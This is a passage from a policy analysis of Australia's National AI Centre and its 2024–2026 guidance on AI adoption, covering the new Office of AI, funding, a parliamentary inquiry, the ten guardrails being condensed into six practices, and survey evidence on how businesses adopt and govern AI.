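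Under the plan, enforcing the law remains the job of existing regulators rather than either body, and the institute gives the regulators technical advice. Separating the two bodies is sensible, because an organisation that promotes a technology is badly placed to test its dangers. The separation would be stronger if they did not answer to the same minister, who is responsible for both the industry's growth and the safety of its products.

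### The Office of AI

In July 2026 the government added an Office of AI outside the industry department, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. *Australia to create Office of AI* (2026), an AFP report in The Citizen, says the office will coordinate Australia's response to the opportunities and challenges of AI. iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office* describes its purpose more narrowly, as coordinating regulation. The government announced the office together with a set of Australian Standards for AI. According to *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026), the standards promise protection for creative workers and clear rules for data centres.

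*Australia backs new AI office as tech leaders urge standards* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the office could also shape how Australian firms adopt AI, which is the centre's own subject. It added that technology executives thought standards and security would decide whether the gains outweighed the risks. By September the Prime Minister's department was running a public consultation on the future of AI training and large data centres, announced in *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*.

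This partly defeats the purpose of the 2024 move, which brought the centre into the Department so that policy and outreach would be in one place. Two years later, the government made a different department, with more authority over the rest of government, responsible for coordinating AI policy. The centre still works alongside the AI Safety Institute and the Department's policy staff, but it is again in a separate organisation from the officials who coordinate the rules. The government does not seem to have explained how the centre and the office will work together, or announced any change in the centre's reporting line.

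### Funding and the 2026 parliamentary inquiry

The centre's current budget is hard to establish. The main AI item in the May 2026 Budget was up to $70 million for "AI Accelerator" rounds of the Cooperative Research Centres program, which funds joint projects between businesses and researchers. Pollock (2026), in *AI Accelerator initiative and Digital ID development win big*, listed the $39.9 million from 2024 among earlier investments and reported no new funding for the centre.

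The 2024 budget statements allocated the Department $5.4 million for the whole AI measure in 2026–27 and $5.6 million in 2027–28, the last year shown, which gives a rough upper limit on the centre's funding. If the centre received all of the 2026–27 amount and nothing from other sources, it would have about twice the $2.7 million it had in its last year at CSIRO. The $5.4 million would pay for about two dozen people at the Department's average operating cost of roughly $230,000 per employee in 2024–25. The Department does not appear to publish the centre's actual staff numbers.

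Both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee delivered its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations. It found that small and medium-sized businesses want to use AI more but lack the capacity and the money, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It recommended programs and awareness campaigns to show businesses what AI could do for them, and asked the government to work with unions and industry to raise productivity, "especially for Small and Medium Enterprises".

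Much of this is already the centre's job. Guidance and awareness campaigns can help businesses that do not know where to start, but do little for those that cannot afford the software or staff.

The committee also supported an AI Safety Regulator, which the Prime Minister had raised on 10 November when announcing mandatory safety and security protections. A regulator would have legal powers that the centre and the AI Safety Institute lack. In late November the recommendations were still with the government, and none had become law.

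## The centre's guidance on adopting AI, 2024 to 2026

On 5 September 2024, two months after the centre joined the Department, the government published its first detailed guidance for organisations that use AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) set out ten "guardrails". The centre developed it with Data61, the Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute. It also consulted regulators, industry associations and the consumer group Choice, but the standard's acknowledgements name no trade union.

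The standard covered developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them to provide a product or service, such as a shop that buys a chatbot for its website. The centre focused on deployers because they were the majority of Australian businesses using AI and needed the most help. It left detailed advice for developers to a later version.

### The ten guardrails

In brief, an organisation should:

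1. set up and publish a process that makes people accountable for AI
2. identify and manage risks
3. protect its AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
4. test systems before using them and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure people can intervene
6. tell people when AI makes decisions, talks to them or generates content
7. let people challenge how it uses AI and the results
8. share information with suppliers and customers that handle the same system
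9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance
10. consult the people its systems affect, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness

Four fictional companies showed how this might work. One, a retail chain with about 300 customers a day, considered using facial recognition to catch shoplifters. At 99 per cent accuracy, the system could misidentify three people a day. Staff then learned that accuracy fell to 95 per cent for some racial groups, an error rate five times as high, and the company decided not to buy it. The example was useful for a body that promotes AI because it showed that following the guidance could mean rejecting a product.

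### The mandatory guardrails that did not follow

On the same day, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Nine closely matched the voluntary ones, and the tenth would have required conformity assessments, which check that a system meets the rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) offered three ways to make the guardrails law: amend existing laws sector by sector, pass framework legislation that other laws would draw on, or pass a single AI Act.

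The voluntary standard was therefore partly preparation for regulation, and the government told businesses that adopting it early would help them comply later. The AIIA (2024) wanted the mandatory guardrails in force before the next election. Consultation lasted only a month, but the government had published 275 submissions by mid-October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis 2024).

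The election came and went without a law on mandatory guardrails. *Australian Government Wants Responses on Proposals for Mandatory AI Guardrails* (Werner, 2024), in an August 2025 update, described the proposal as still at the design stage. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left enforcement to existing regulators.

### From ten guardrails to six practices

The centre replaced the standard's main text on 21 October 2025. Companies with more AI experience had found the standard useful, but most of the industry wanted something simpler, especially for SMEs. The centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and extended them to developers. The table gives the main guardrails that went into each practice and one early action for it.

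| Practice | An early action | Main guardrails merged |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Put a senior leader in charge of all AI use | Accountability |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Give people a way to challenge AI decisions | Challenges; consultation |
| Measure and manage risks | Screen each use of AI for unacceptable or serious risks | Risk management |
| Share essential information | List every AI system in a register, including AI inside other software | Telling people; supply chain; records |
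| Test and monitor | Ask the supplier for proof of proper testing | Testing; data and system protection |
| Maintain human control | Create points where a person can pause, override or shut down the system | Human intervention |

The guidance comes in two versions. "Foundations" is an introduction for organisations new to AI. It is ten pages long, compared with more than 60 for the old standard, and lists 30 actions, 13 of them under "getting started". The implementation version, for technical and governance specialists, gives detailed steps under the same six headings and marks which ones apply particularly to developers or deployers.

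The centre also supplies a screening tool that helps an organisation decide how much oversight a particular use of AI needs, a policy template for drafting its internal rules, and a register template for recording its AI systems. These tools are probably more useful to a small firm than the implementation version, because few small firms have a governance specialist to work through it.

### What changed in the text

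The centre kept most of the old subjects, including the right to challenge a decision, and added several new ones. It now advises organisations to plan how to retire an AI system and to report serious incidents to regulators or the public. It also advises developers of general-purpose AI to test whether their models could assist cyberattacks or provide information about chemical and biological weapons. The old standard was written mainly for deployers and had nothing so specific on dangerous capabilities.

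Other requirements became weaker or disappeared:

- An organisation had to adopt all ten guardrails to adopt the standard completely. It can now start with a few actions under each practice and add more later.
- The old standard called for tests on representative data that the developer had not used in training. The new text has no such rule, although this is a basic protection against misleadingly good results.
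- A system's own developers were not to lead its audits. The centre now asks for independent reviews of testing in higher-risk cases, but has dropped the rule about who leads an audit.
- Nine of the ten guardrails came with advice on buying from suppliers. Parts of it survive in the new steps on supply chains, but the separate advice has gone, even though businesses had asked the centre for more help with procurement.
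- The four fictional companies have gone, and only short illustrations remain.

The standard warned organisations not to let the benefits of AI distract them from possible harm. The implementation version also advised them to consider the consequences of not using the system. This is reasonable, since avoiding a useful tool has drawbacks too, but it makes the guidance more favourable to adoption. The centre also removed the statement that the guidance indicated what future legislation might look like.

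Simplifying the text was right for SMEs, who were unlikely to read 60 pages of technical requirements. But the centre could have shortened the introduction without removing the rules on test data and audits from the specialist version.

### An illustrative case: screening job applicants

A hypothetical building supplies firm with 20 staff receives 100 applications for a sales job and wants to buy an AI tool to rank them. The centre warns that a biased recruitment tool could reject hundreds of qualified people before anyone notices.

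The managing director takes charge of the firm's use of AI and makes the office manager accountable for this tool. They use the policy template to write basic rules: staff may not paste applications into public chatbots, and the tool may not reject anyone by itself.

Next, they consider whom the screening tool might treat unfairly, such as older applicants, people with disability and parents returning to work. They set up an email address where applicants can ask for a person to review a decision. They assess this particular use of AI, which needs much closer oversight than using a chatbot to write the job advertisement. They record the product, its purpose, its limits and the person accountable in the register, and tell applicants that AI will help rank them.

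Testing for bias is harder. The firm asks the supplier for results broken down by group, then tries the tool on last year's applications from 50 men and 50 women. If it shortlists 20 men and 10 women, the firm should stop and find out why. But a gap of four or five people could easily be chance, and the centre does not say how large a gap is acceptable. The firm also cannot test for bias against people with disability if few applicants mention a disability, so it would have to rely heavily on the supplier's evidence.

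Finally, the office manager reads every application the tool ranks poorly before the firm rejects anyone, and can switch the tool off and sort applications by hand. This protects applicants but removes much of the time saving. For 100 applications, the firm might sensibly decide the tool is not worth buying.

### How many businesses use AI

The centre's main evidence on adoption is the SME AI Pulse, a monthly survey by Fifth Quadrant. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 43 per cent of SMEs reported some use of AI. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) described the market as "slowly but meaningfully moving forward", although the figure had fallen from 45 per cent in the previous quarter.

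Fifth Quadrant surveys at least 400 owners and decision-makers each month and weights the answers by industry, state and business size. With about 1,200 responses in a quarter, chance could move the result by nearly three percentage points either way. The small fall may therefore be due to chance, and so may the "rebound" to 44 per cent in February.

Official figures are much lower. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, based on a survey of nearly 7,000 businesses, reports that about 12 per cent used AI in 2024–25. The rate was 11 per cent among small and micro businesses, 22 per cent among medium-sized ones and 35 per cent among large ones. National Australia Bank's survey *Embracing AI* is much closer to the Pulse, with 42 per cent of SMEs using AI in late 2025 and 40 per cent in early 2026.

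Timing explains some of the difference, because the bureau asked about the year to June 2025, but adoption is unlikely to have quadrupled in a few months. The surveys probably also differ in what they count as using AI and in which businesses they reach. The bureau's figure is the safer guide to the whole economy because its sample is far larger. The Pulse is more useful for tracking changes in adoption and learning why businesses hesitate to adopt AI.

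Among businesses with no plans to adopt AI, about 65 per cent distrusted its decisions or wanted to keep people in control, and 54 per cent said AI was not relevant to them. Better guidance might reassure the first group, but the second may be right that AI is not relevant to them, and their low adoption is not necessarily a problem for the government to solve.

### Whether businesses follow the guidance

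In the Pulse, only about half of AI users check the system's output before it affects customers, which Leaver presents as the most common safeguard. Fewer tell customers they use AI or give them a formal way to raise concerns.

The Responsible AI Index, which the centre sponsors, examines such practices in more detail. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people responsible for AI strategy through an online business panel in April and May 2025. All worked for organisations with at least 20 employees that were using AI or introducing it. The results therefore don't cover the smallest firms, which are a large part of the centre's audience.

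Respondents said which of 45 practices their organisation had adopted or planned to adopt. The researchers gave two points for each adopted practice and one for each planned one, then converted the total to a score out of 100. Because plans earn points, the scores overstate what organisations actually do.

The best-known result is that 78 per cent agreed with statements about the ethical performance of their AI, but only 29 per cent had put the relevant practices in place. The centre attributes both figures to the 2025 Index, but they are almost certainly older. *Moving towards responsible AI* (2024), by the law firm Allens, and Western Independent's *AI accountability in business* (2024) both reported the same figures from the previous year's Index. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) used data collected in March and April 2024, before the voluntary standard existed.

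The 29 per cent figure is probably an average across many practices, not the share of organisations that had adopted all of them. In four of the five areas the 2024 Index covered, adoption rates for individual practices ranged from 18 to 46 per cent.

The 2025 survey found a similar gap on human oversight. Fifth Quadrant's *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025) reports that 58 per cent were confident about their oversight but only 23 per cent had fully implemented it. People seem to overestimate how carefully their own organisations use AI, which is a good reason to doubt any survey that relies on their answers.

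The Index shows no sign that the standard improved conduct. The average score was 44 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, when the standard had been available for seven months. The centre wrote in the new guidance that responsible practice was "progressing", citing a rise from 8 to 12 per cent in the share of organisations in the top category, but did not mention the average. The list of practices had also grown from 38 to 45, so these small changes are hard to interpret.

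The 2025 survey ended five months before the six practices appeared, so it cannot show their effect. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* describes later results from nearly 250 organisations, but these chose to assess themselves online and are unlikely to be typical. The Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* counts more than 27,000 "interactions with AI guidance materials", but someone can open a document without changing anything at work. The centre could learn more by asking businesses in the Pulse whether they have used the guidance and following the same businesses over time.

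### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

Nobody checks whether a business follows the six practices, and a business that ignores them faces no penalty. Careful businesses are the most likely to read the guidance, and those that cause the most harm can carry on as before.

The government made this argument itself in 2024. In its proposals for mandatory guardrails, it reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments were "insufficient to prevent harms occurring". It also said the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Some of industry supported regulation too, since the AIIA had asked for the guardrails to be introduced quickly.

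Ministers now reply that existing laws apply to AI. The implementation version lists many of them, including privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination, negligence, and workplace health and safety law. In 2022 a court ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay $44.7 million under existing consumer law for misleading consumers, after its ranking algorithm favoured booking sites that paid higher fees.

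But Trivago paid after its customers had already lost money, and a well-resourced regulator brought the case. A rejected job applicant is in a much weaker position. Discrimination is unlawful whether a person or a machine is responsible, but the applicant may never learn that an AI tool was involved. Under the guidance, employers should disclose this, and the mandatory guardrails would probably have required them to. New privacy rules on the transparency of some automated decisions take effect on 10 December 2026 and may partly fix this problem.

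Existing laws and voluntary guidance are reasonable for low-risk uses, such as drafting advertisements or predicting stock levels. But they are not enough for decisions about jobs, loans or medical care, where people can suffer serious harm without knowing the cause. The government seems to have moved some way back towards regulation since the National AI Plan. The Prime Minister announced mandatory safety and security protections in November 2026, though they are not yet law.

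### AI.gov.au and newer advice

The centre's guidance now also appears on AI.gov.au, with the advice unchanged. A July 2026 copy of the foundations version has the same six practices and is still dated October 2025. The old standard, with its ten guardrails, remains on the Department's website with a note that the new guidance "evolves" it. This could confuse a business that finds the old standard first.

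SMEs also gained a phone line in July 2026. It may suit the 19 per cent who told the Pulse they did not know how to use AI in their business. Hickin (2026), in *Building AI capability through collaboration*, acknowledged that many still needed support, citing NAB research in which SMEs scored only 3.8 out of 10 for workforce readiness.

Another checklist is unlikely to solve this. In NAB's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), only 13 per cent of SMEs wanted a clear list of dos and don'ts. The bank concluded that support should focus on real business examples, simple training and reassurance about data security. The centre should consider restoring detailed cases like those in the 2024 standard, preferably with real companies.

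The guidance also gives little advice on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software on their own. Apart from a passing reference in its introduction, the foundations version mentions them only in an action on risk management, which tells organisations to account for the differences between types of AI. The implementation version adds that developers should control which tools a system can reach. Leaver found that few SMEs used agents, but they were already common in larger organisations. In the 2025 Index, 38 per cent of organisations in the biggest category, those scoring from 25 to 49, had introduced them. A small firm that wants an agent to answer customers and issue refunds can apply the general advice on testing and human control, but it must still decide for itself how much money the agent may spend, which accounts it may open and when it must ask a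 person first.
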